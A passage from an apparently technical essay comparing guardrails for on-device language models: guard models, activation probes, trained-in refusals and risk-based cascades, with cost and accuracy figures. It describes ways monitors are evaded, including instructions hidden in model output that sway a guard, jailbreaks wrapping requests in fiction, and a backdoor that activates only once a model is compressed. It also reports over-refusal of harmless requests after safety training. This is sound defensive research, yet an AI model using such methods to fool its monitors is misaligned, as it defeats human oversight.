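Designers who respond to those refusals by letting a confident doer overrule the checker defeat the pattern, because a faulty doer can be confident too. A heartbeat signal, which the doer sends to show that it is still running, is also weak evidence that the doer is working properly, because a timer can keep sending it after most of the doer's software has crashed. Engineers can test a design by assuming that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the system and tries to cause as much harm as it can. If such a doer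 could cause harm, it is relevant to safety and needs a high grade of its own.

### Three levels in an engine controller

The E-Gas concept, named after the electronic gas pedal, has been used to safeguard car engines since the 1990s. With an electronic pedal, software controls the engine's torque, and a software fault could make the car accelerate on its own. According to Texas Instruments (2023), a working group of the German car industry association VDA developed the concept, which can also be used in other systems.

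*Method for Controlling a Vehicle Drive Unit*, a patent application by Doerr, Niemann and colleagues (2009), describes the three levels of the EGAS architecture. Level 1 controls the engine and sets its target torque. Level 2 reacts if the engine's actual torque exceeds the permitted maximum. Level 3 checks that the computer itself works. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a blog post by the automotive engineer nvdungx, describes Level 3 as using a physically separate monitoring module that sends test questions to the main controller and checks the answers. If the answers are wrong, the module can trigger a safe reaction without the controller's help.

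Level 2 is the checker. It estimates the actual torque from measurements, such as the air quantity and ignition angle in a petrol engine, or the current, voltage and speed of an electric motor. It calculates the allowable torque from the pedal position and from any system allowed to request more, such as cruise control. In a hybrid car, it adds up the torque of both motors. Suppose the combustion engine may deliver 180 newton metres and the electric motor 60, and they actually deliver 190 and 45. The total is 235 against an allowed 240, so Level 2 does nothing. It can make this check without working out which mix of the two saves the most fuel or how to time the injection, both of which Level 1 has to do.

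Even so, Level 2 isn't trivial. Doerr and colleagues require Level 2 to detect its inputs independently, because Level 1 may have misread them. They also require a counterpart in Level 2 for every Level 1 function that affects torque. So of the functions engineers add to Level 1, only those that affect torque make the checker grow.

E-Gas also doesn't fully separate its levels. In the designs that Texas Instruments and nvdungx describe, Levels 1 and 2 can share one microcontroller, and only part of Level 3 sits outside it. To compensate, Level 2 stores every variable twice, tests the memory repeatedly, and checks that its own steps run in the right order. nvdungx considers the concept a good fit up to ASIL B and prefers duplicated processing for C and D. Under the guidelines in the same post, monitoring should be simple enough to build into a dedicated chip, and the shutoff paths should be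 tested in every driving cycle.

### From torque to text

These checkers are small because engineers could reduce the danger to something a simple program can calculate, such as whether items are out of order, a path is too close to an obstacle, or torque is too high. Harmful text has no comparable measure. Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, first tried filtering prompts by keyword, but found that this missed the meaning of a query and didn't generalise. A guardrail for free text therefore has to understand language to some extent, which at present takes a trained model.

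Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model for phones, shows how much smaller a model can be when its job is narrower. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (*LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024) started from a general language model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The guard needs only 20 of them to write "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a hazard category. Deleting the rest cut the final layer from 263 million parameters to about 41,000. They could shrink the rest of the model much less, because the guard still has to read whatever the user and the task model write. They removed 4 of its 16 main blocks and narrowed the others, which left 1.1 billion parameters.

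A more important difference for safety is that, unlike the check in Sha's embedded sorting system, no guard model has been proved correct. That proof is why Sha's system is correct with any fast program. Fedorov and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to bypass their guard model or change its behaviour with instructions hidden in the text. A task model's output could therefore contain instructions that influence the guard checking it, which resembles a doer overruling its checker. By the malicious-doer test, a task model behind such a guard is still relevant to safety.

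*TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to assure autonomous vehicles, makes a more modest claim for monitors. It recommends them to reduce the trust that a machine learning component needs, and advises against assuming that different components fail independently. A guard model can reduce that trust by providing an extra chance to catch a harmful request, and its value depends on its measured performance.

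The fallback is easier for text than for machines, because an app whose guard blocks an answer can refuse the request and needs no second controller. Apple's framework, described in the first section, screens both prompts and responses. Google has published ShieldGemma, a family of open guard models built on Gemma 2.

### Three guards measured on phones

Fedorov and colleagues compressed Llama Guard from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed parts of the network, stored the weights at 4 bits, and trained the small model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters. On the CPU of a Motorola Razr phone, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens a second. On Meta's internal test set, its F1 score in English was 0.904 and its false alarm rate was 8.4%. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect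 score is 1. The 8-billion-parameter guard scored 0.939 with 4.0% false alarms but took up 14.9 GB.

The compressed model did slightly better than the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version in English but worse in French, where the F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.873 and the false alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. A maker who tested only in English would have missed this decline.

LiteLMGuard is far smaller. Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million parameters, on 2,440 prompts generated with ChatGPT, split evenly between prompts a model should answer and prompts it should refuse. On three phones, a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, the guard took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average, though individual prompts on the Pixel took up to 480 milliseconds. Nakka and colleagues don't report memory use, but at 32 bits per parameter the weights would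 take up about 60 MB.

LiteLMGuard's filtering accuracy of 94% is the share of harmful prompts it stopped, which implies that it missed about 6%. The two test sets contain 170 requests, which Nakka and colleagues sent both directly and in two disguised forms. Because all the requests were harmful, a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On prompts like those in its training data, which include harmless ones, LiteLMGuard made errors on 1.6% of one class and 2.9% of the other. That test doesn't show how it would treat a phone owner's ordinary messages.

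The same tests do show that size alone doesn't make a guard resistant to attacks. Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, stopped all 50 requests in one of the sets when they were direct, but only 2 when an attack called DeepInception wrapped them in layers of fiction. LiteLMGuard stopped all 50 of the wrapped requests. Only ShieldGemma scored better overall than LiteLMGuard, and it is more than a hundred times larger.

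Shieldstral, the 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral whose false alarms the first section calculated, is the most demanding of the three. litert-community ran it on the CPU of an iPhone 17 Pro. For a 95-token prompt, the first verdict took 2.8 seconds and later ones about 1.8. Memory use peaked at 1.2 to 1.5 GB. Compression to 4 bits did little harm here. On the CPU, it changed the model's verdict on 4 of 200 texts, all of them borderline cases. An image took 10 to 12 seconds because the model turns it into 420 tokens.

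| | LiteLMGuard | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Shieldstral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15 million | 1.1 billion | 3 billion |
| Memory | about 60 MB for weights (estimate) | 440 MB for weights | 1.2–1.5 GB at peak |
| Delay | 135 ms on average | up to 2.5 s to first token | 1.8 s warm, 2.8 s cold |
| Accuracy | stops 94% of harmful prompts | F1 0.90 in English | F1 0.86 |
| False alarm rate | not measured on the same prompts | 8.4% in English | about 27% |
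| Test device | OnePlus 12, Pixel 8, Samsung S21 | Motorola Razr, CPU | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU |

The accuracy rows can't be used to rank the guards because each comes from a different test set. The memory and delay rows are more useful because they show that a separate guard model can range from a component the user would hardly notice to one as large as the task model.

### Changing one model without touching the other

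A separate guard is also easier to maintain. Phone makers replace their task models often, and content rules change on a separate schedule. Fedorov and colleagues note that a guard model needs neither the architecture nor the weights of the model it protects, so a maker can update either model without changing the other.

Shieldstral takes this furthest. It takes its policy as plain text along with the content, and answers one yes-or-no question about that content. A developer can add a rule by writing a sentence, without retraining the model. But each call should cover only one policy, so at 1.8 seconds per call, checking five policies would take 9 seconds even for a short text.

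Nakka and colleagues give the best evidence that a guard survives a change of task model. They put the same LiteLMGuard in front of seven models, and compared how often each gave an unsafe response to 120 harmful requests with and without it:

| Task model | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2.5 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| RedPajama | 93.3% | 2.5% |
| Phi-2 | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemma | 13.3% | 0.8% |
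| Phi-3.5 | 5.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-2 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

These results are for direct requests. AutoDAN, an attack that automatically searches for effective wording, still got unsafe responses from the three weakest models 17% to 18% of the time with the guard on. The guard made the largest difference when the task model had almost no protection of its own. With Llama-3.2, it prevented 2 unsafe responses out of 120, which is a small benefit if the guard also blocks harmless requests.

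A separate guard helps most when the task model itself may be compromised. Nakka and colleagues cite an attack by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models to behave well at full precision and harmfully once compressed for a phone. A developer who tests the full-precision version would find nothing wrong. The tampering doesn't affect a guard with its own weights. But LiteLMGuard reads only prompts, so it would miss a compromised model that answers a harmless question harmfully. It also runs inside the chat app, so a user can avoid it by running the same model in another app. Nakka and colleagues suggest making the guard a system service available to all apps.

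Separate updates are also useful in aviation. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a planned standard for monitors on drones. The aim was for the US aviation regulator to accept a monitor built to the standard as sufficient, so that makers could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. The same approach would save a lot of work for a language model that changes several times a year.

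The two models are less independent in practice than they look in the diagrams. Fedorov and colleagues trained their guard for English on labelled answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. If a new task model writes in a different style, its answers will differ from those the guard learned from, so the maker still has to test the two models together. The guard's scores can also depend on the processor. litert-community found that running the same 8-bit Shieldstral on the GPU instead of the CPU shifted its scores more than the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit weights did. A developer who uses a threshold other than the default therefore has to set it again on the processor the product will use.

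### The price in memory and reading time

Memory reserved for a guard is unavailable to the task model even while the guard is idle. Freeing it between checks would save space but delay the guard's verdicts. Shieldstral takes 5.2 seconds to load, so if the phone has removed it from memory, a verdict takes about 8 seconds instead of 1.8. If the app shows the answer when a verdict is late, anyone who can overload the phone can bypass the guard. If the app refuses instead, the user loses answers whenever the phone is busy. Reserving memory and processor time avoids both problems, provided that the phone's shared chip can guarantee them.

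A phone's memory limits can rule out a large guard. The 4-bit task model with 3 billion parameters from the earlier example needs 1.4 GiB, and Shieldstral's main block of weights adds 1.8 GiB, for a total of 3.2 GiB. An ordinary iPhone app is limited to 2.1 GiB, and litert-community reports that even apps with extended permissions have stayed below 3 GiB, so the two models would not fit if the limit applies to their sum. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 would fit, since it and the task model need about 1.8 GiB together.

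A device with enough memory for a separate checker could use that memory for a larger task model instead. At 4 bits, the 1.5 GB that Shieldstral can occupy would hold another 3 billion parameters, enough to double the size of the task model. Llama Guard's 440 MB would hold a little under 1 billion, and LiteLMGuard's 60 MB about 120 million. For an assistant that mostly summarises its owner's notes, doubling the task model could well be the better use of the memory.

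But the larger task model also takes longer to answer. On the hypothetical device from the first section, a 3-billion-parameter task model needed 6.5 seconds to read 500 tokens and write 200. A guard of the same size would read all 700 tokens in 2.1 seconds, bringing the total to 8.6 seconds. A 6-billion-parameter task model would need 13 seconds, because the processor fetches twice as many weights for every token it writes. The guard takes up as much memory as the extra 3 billion parameters, but the processor fetches most of its weights only once per check. The larger model's added time counts against the objection that a guard wastes memory.

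The time the guard spends processing text is harder to justify. The guard has different weights from the task model, so it can't reuse the task model's intermediate results and must process the text from the start. It may process the prompt twice if it checks the prompt before the task model starts and the whole conversation afterwards. On the iPhone's CPU, Shieldstral processed about 56 tokens a second. At that speed, the 700-token conversation would take 12.5 seconds and a 2,000-token email thread would take 36 seconds. A phone's GPU would be several times faster, but the task model is likely to run there. Keeping the guard on the CPU stops the two models from competing for the same arithmetic units, though they still share memory bandwidth.

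LiteLMGuard is small enough to avoid most of this delay. Its check takes 135 milliseconds, which is fast enough to answer the objection for short prompts but not for long inputs. Standard ELECTRA models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so a guard of this type has to split the email thread into at least four pieces and judge each separately. A harmful instruction could get through if it is recognizable only when two pieces are read together. The larger guard can read the whole thread at once, but on the CPU this would take longer than the task model needs to produce its answer.

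## The case for reading safety from the task model's own computation

People who favour probes think it is wasteful for a guard model to process the prompt separately, because the task model has to process all of it anyway. If the task model has to identify a request as being about making a weapon in order to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of that, which a probe can look for. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds that a guard model has access only to the input and output text, while activations can show harmful intent before the task model has generated any text.

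### From activations to a score

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer outputs for one token. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,072 numbers. If we include the input to the first layer, a 500-token prompt produces about 45 million numbers, which a probe has to reduce to a single number.

The simplest design is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline. It reads one layer, averages the hidden states of all the tokens and takes a weighted sum of the result:

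- score = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n + b

Here xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Developers find w and b by training the probe on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the task model. On the device, a request whose score exceeds a threshold triggers the guardrail.

An average gives every token the same influence, although a few words may decide whether a request is harmful. A probe with attention learns how much each token should count:

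- influence of token j: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
- summary: v = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ
- score = w · v + b

The probe calculates the relevance sⱼ from the token's hidden state, using a second list of learned weights.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, apply this kind of summary twice, first to the tokens within each layer and then to the layers. They compare three designs on Llama 3.2 3B:

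- Direct pooling takes the average or the largest value at each position. Only the final weighted sum has parameters, about 3,000 of them.
- A scoring gate learns one list of 3,072 weights for each of the 29 sets of hidden states and one more for combining the layers. That makes 30 × 3,072, or about 92,000 parameters, and the final sum brings the total close to 100,000.
- Multi-head self-attention compares the tokens with one another before summarising them. It needs 30 blocks of four matrices, each 3,072 by 96, for a total of 35 million parameters.

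Even the largest design has only about 1% as many parameters as the task model.

All three have to wait for the last layer, so they produce a result only at the end of prefill. Reading fewer layers would save little time, because the scoring gate relied mostly on layers 17 to 28 to detect toxic prompts. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which describes a standalone guard, objects that a probe therefore can't screen a request before the task model processes it. On the hypothetical device from the first section, a blocked 500-token request would waste 1.5 seconds of prefill. If harmful requests are rare, this uses much less compute than running a second model on every harmless request.

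A probe can read the activations again after the answer, when they contain more information. *HARISSA* (2026) used probes on a local device to predict whether a model's answers to medical exam questions were correct. A probe that read the activations before the answer had an AUROC of 0.63, and one that read them afterwards had 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Correctness is a different target from harm, but a safety probe can also read the activations after the answer, without the device having to process the conversation again.

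### The measured cost

Meyoyan and Del Corro timed the three probes on 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens. They compared them with the usual arrangement, in which a guard model screens the prompt before the task model starts:

| Check added to the 3-billion-parameter task model | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Direct pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Scoring gate | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
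| Multi-head self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5, 780 million parameters | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The task model generated only one token per prompt in this test, so every check looks slow relative to the task. If the model had written 200 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, taking about 4 seconds, the largest probe's extra 14 milliseconds would have added 0.3% instead of 52%, and Llama Guard's extra 97 milliseconds would have added 2.4% instead of 366%. The one-token figures are still a fair guide to how much longer the user waits for the first word.

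A longer answer doesn't reduce the memory that a guard model needs. Uncompressed, Llama Guard 3 adds 16 GB, which is too much for a phone. But phone makers would use a compressed guard. The weights of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 take up 440 MB, slightly less than the 471 MB that the largest probe added to peak memory. The probe's parameters take up 140 MB at most, so the rest is probably hidden states and intermediate results. A product could summarise each layer's hidden states as soon as the task model computes them and then discard them, which should remove much of that overhead.

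A probe also takes longer than its parameter count suggests. The largest probe has 1% of the task model's parameters but lengthened the one-token run by half. Direct pooling does almost no arithmetic and still took 3 milliseconds. Developers therefore need to time a probe on the actual device. The time saved also depends on which guard model the probe replaces. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models.

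### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Meyoyan and Del Corro tested the probes on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts that people sent to chatbots, and on WildGuardMix, a larger and partly synthetic set. These are F1 scores on a scale of 100:

| Check | ToxicChat, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on other data | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 |
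| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 82.2 | – | – |
| WildGuard | – | 70.8 | 88.9 |

The best probe slightly outscored a separate classifier with 780 million parameters when both were trained on ToxicChat. When the probe was trained on WildGuardMix instead, its ToxicChat score fell from 84.5 to 72.9. Phone users will write prompts unlike those in any training set, so the lower score better predicts how a probe would do in a product.

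WildGuard, a guard model from the team that made WildGuardMix, has the same weakness as the probes. It scored 88.9 on that team's data and 70.8 on ToxicChat, almost the same pattern as the best probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro treat such comparisons as indicative only, because the models differ in design and training data. Among the probes, those that use less compute lost more points. Direct pooling, which uses the least compute, was the least dependable on new material, losing 20 points on ToxicChat when its training data changed.

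### Probes in Google's Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Gemini runs in data centres, but the method would work the same way on a phone.

The main difficulty was long prompts. If 20 harmful tokens sit in a 2,000-token email thread, they contribute only 1% of an average over all the tokens. Attention can give them more influence, but Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate keeps each token's relevance between −1 and 1, so no token can count more than e², or about 7.4, times as much as another. The 20 tokens could then have at most 7% of the total influence.

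Kramár and colleagues tried designs that look for the worst passage instead. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned features and adds up those scores. The design they selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, again with attention, and takes the highest window. They trained both only on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens:

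| Check | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the check | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

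The window probe missed as many short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed twice as many as Gemini when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories. A probe only compares activations with patterns it has learned, so it can't reason about a story's purpose the way a language model can.

Long prompts are a smaller problem on a phone than in these tests. Most prompts a phone would process are shorter than 10,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues classify attacks of almost that length as short, and even the linear probe caught 86% of the short attacks. Their tests cover only one kind of harm and only requests, not answers. They recommend pairing the probe with a language model that judges the uncertain cases, and Anthropic has studied probes for the same role in a cascade.

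### Borrowing the weights instead of the activations

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design for phones, reused the task model differently. It turned the model into its own guard with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 49,000 weights to the original 9.4 million.

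With *LoRA-Guard*, the device switches the adapters on to check a text and reads the verdict from a small classifier. It switches them off for chat, so the guard can't make the task model's answers worse. Elesedy and colleagues report that this method adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than earlier guard models needed, with no loss of accuracy.

Running the safety check through adapters on the task model saves memory but not time. The adapters change the activations, so the device can't reuse the ones it computed during the chat and has to run the text through the full task model again. On the hypothetical device, checking a 700-token conversation with the 3-billion-parameter task model would take 2.1 seconds, three times as long as with a separate 1-billion-parameter guard. The design suits an app whose users can wait, on a phone that has no room for a second model.

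### Safety trained into the task model

Training the task model to refuse harmful requests adds no parameters, but it can make the model worse at its main job. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Safety Tax*. They started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. It averaged 63.4% on three mathematics and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour.

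Training on examples that refused after a short, fixed thought cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the model's average on the three tests to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it scored before it learned to reason. Examples with longer reasoning lowered the average only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions. To make up for a loss as large as the first, a phone maker might need a much larger task model, which would use far more memory and time than a guard.

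Later work has changed this finding considerably. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same kind of direct refusals but restricted the changes to low-rank adapters. Even with rank-1 adapters, the models became about as safe as with full training and kept most of their reasoning ability. The researchers suggest that refusing involves only a few directions in the weights, so full training disturbs many others for no benefit. The method didn't work for models trained to follow instructions without extended reasoning, as many phone assistants are.

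Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage from safety training came from examples written in another model's style. Training on direct refusals cut their 7-billion-parameter model's average from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the average fell only to 48.7%, and its safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that methods up to then had reduced the loss but not removed it.

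*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing it. The method trains for safety and reasoning together, and whenever a change that improves safety would harm reasoning, it subtracts the conflicting part. The average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a realistic size for a phone, and fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion.

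But the 7-billion-parameter model also began to refuse harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, most of them chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 5%. After safety training it refused 48%, and extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22%. So the large loss of ability that Huang and colleagues found was mostly a result of how they trained, and developers can now avoid most of it. But the model still refuses more harmless requests than it did originally, and tests of mathematics and coding don't measure this.

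Trained-in safety can also take time on the device. Sun and colleagues train the model to write an assessment of every request, including harmless ones, before it answers. If that assessment took 100 tokens, it would add 2.5 seconds on the hypothetical device, compared with 0.7 seconds for the separate guard's whole check.

### The objection from functional safety

A safety engineer would not count a probe as a second component, because it depends on the task model's weights, its copy of the prompt, its memory and its processor time. If the task model has never learned that a certain slang term refers to a drug, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect. Meyoyan and Del Corro accept that probes inherit the gaps of the model they read and can fail silently on new kinds of harm. They add that a dedicated guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

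Reading safety from the task model's own computation departs far from established practice, such as the E-Gas concept for engine control. The E-Gas checker has to detect its inputs independently, in case the main function has misread them, whereas a probe receives all its inputs from the function it checks. Under ISO 26262, two components that aren't sufficiently independent can't split a safety grade between them. Giving the whole grade to the probe wouldn't help either, because its verdict depends on every weight in the layers below the one it reads, so the grade would also apply to the task model, which nobody can verify.

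Model updates are a further problem because a probe, unlike a guard model that reads text, is trained on the activations of one particular model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. After compression, only 1.9% of the tests showed a large drop, which Duan defined as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. The figure was 43% after fine-tuning with adapters and 54% after fine-tuning on top of a compressed model. A maker can therefore compress a model for a phone without much risk to the probe, but has to recheck the probe after fine-tuning.

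A stable AUROC doesn't show that the probe still works as intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to stop 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the task model without changing the threshold. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC moved by at most 0.006 in every comparison where the rate changed. An update can raise the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which keeps their order the same but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold.

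### What defenders of probes can answer

Probes that fail after a model update can be repaired. Duan found that retraining them on the new activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan also used unlabelled text to fit a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, which repaired all 111 failed probes that needed it.

The mapping alone isn't enough. Shire and Kim tried two versions and found that both preserved AUROC, but one left the false alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. A phone maker can do all this once, before release, and ship the adjusted probe with the new task model. Retraining also takes little compute. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried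 about 100 configurations per dataset, using a single consumer graphics card for training. The maker would still need labelled harmful prompts to check whether the miss rate had changed.

Defenders have to concede most of the objection about independence. They can point out that a guard model isn't fully independent either, but it at least has its own weights.

A better argument for the probe is that it doesn't need an integrity level to be useful. The rule layer that caps a robot's speed and force could meet the required integrity level on its own, while the probe catches harmful requests that no rule can describe. Engineers would not count the probe in the safety case, and it would take almost no compute from the task. Its benefit would depend on how often it catches a harmful request that the task model would have answered, which has to be measured.

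The case for using a probe is strongest on a cheap phone with no room for a guard model, where the realistic alternative is to rely on the task model's own refusals. It is weakest when someone may have tampered with the task model, because all of the probe's evidence comes from that model.

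## The case for spending checking compute by risk

Most of what people ask a phone is harmless, so a guard model that reads every request spends nearly all of its compute on harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 999 of every 1,000 guard passes delay the user and drain the battery without catching anything. Designers who check by risk keep the guard model for cases that look suspicious or could do a lot of damage. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Probes* that a monitor that always uses the same amount of compute suits few inputs well, because a heavy monitor wastes compute on easy cases and a light one may miss subtle ones.

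Risk combines suspicion, the chance that a case is harmful, with stakes, the damage it would do. A further check is worth running if

- p × s × H > c

Here p is the chance that the case is harmful, s is the share of harmful cases the check would stop, H is the harm, and c is the compute the check uses, converted to the same units as H. Nobody can put an exact number on H, but the formula shows why a designer might skip the check on an odd-looking search of the user's own notes and run it on an ordinary-looking bank transfer.

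Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions by risk before checking them. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a developer's computer. Its riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a guard model in a data centre, which checks them in two stages. Actions that only read or search skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo.

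### What a cascade costs and what it misses

In the simplest cascade, the first stage sees every case and either clears it or escalates it, and the second stage decides the escalated cases. If c1 and c2 are the costs of running each stage once, and e is the share of cases that the first stage escalates, then

- expected cost per case = c1 + e × c2

The cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything if e, the fraction of cases it escalates, is below 1 − c1/c2, where c1 and c2 are the compute per case for the first and second stages. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for security work, gives this break-even rule, and *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) derives the same condition for question answering. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, the cascade saves compute as long as it escalates fewer than two thirds of the cases.

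A harmful case gets through if the first stage clears it, or if the first stage escalates it and the second stage clears it:

- miss rate = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2

m1 is the first stage's miss rate. m2 is the second stage's miss rate on the harmful cases that the first stage escalates, which may be easier or harder than harmful cases in general. For harmless cases, both stages have to err before the cascade stops one, so the false alarm rate is f1 × f2, with f2 measured on the harmless cases that the first stage escalates.

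Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show both effects. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. It missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions before deciding, and the two stages together missed 17%. Out of 1,000 such actions, the first stage would clear 66 and escalate 934, and the second would clear about 104 of the 934, so m2 is about 11%. But adding the second stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The test set contained only 52 such unauthorised actions, so three more or fewer misses would change the 17% by almost six points.

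Improving the second stage can't bring the miss rate below m1, because the second stage never receives the cases the first clears. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss in a system that screens requests to a website. The second stage alone caught 99% of attacks of a type absent from the training data. When a simple text classifier went first and forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the cascade caught 19%. Using a stronger language model as the first stage raised this to 79%, and using a set of hand-written rules raised it to 97%. But the same rules gave most attempts to bypass a login the lowest score, so the cascade caught only 29% of those attempts.

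If only the second stage can block a case, the cascade also can't miss fewer harmful cases than the second stage would alone. Kramár and colleagues avoid this limit by giving their probe two thresholds. The probe clears cases that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. If the first stage blocks a share b of the harmful cases outright, the miss rate becomes m1 + (1 − m1 − b) × m2. With m1 at 5% and m2 at 10%, blocking 60% outright would cut the miss rate from 14.5% to 8.5%. Their cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases and had a lower error rate than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. However, nothing corrects the probe's false alarms above the upper threshold.

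### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented cascade for a language model protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to refuse. One guard checked the request and another checked the answer. Together they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the task model and raised the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

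In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two guards with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request while the task model is still writing. It resisted attackers better than the two guards but needed about 50% more compute.

They then put a smaller guard model in front, which used about a third as much compute as the second stage, and set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little.

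The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from an updated second-stage model, which alone gave a threefold reduction. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. The formula predicts 2.3, so there is probably some overhead that the rounded figures don't show.

The final system replaces the first guard model with a probe that takes almost no compute to run, so the average checking compute is close to e × c2. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, and the final score for each escalated case is a weighted average of the probe's score and the guard model's. Average compute should therefore fall from 0.43 to 0.055 units, or 7.9-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues report a fall of about 8-fold. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier.

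| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, two guards | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
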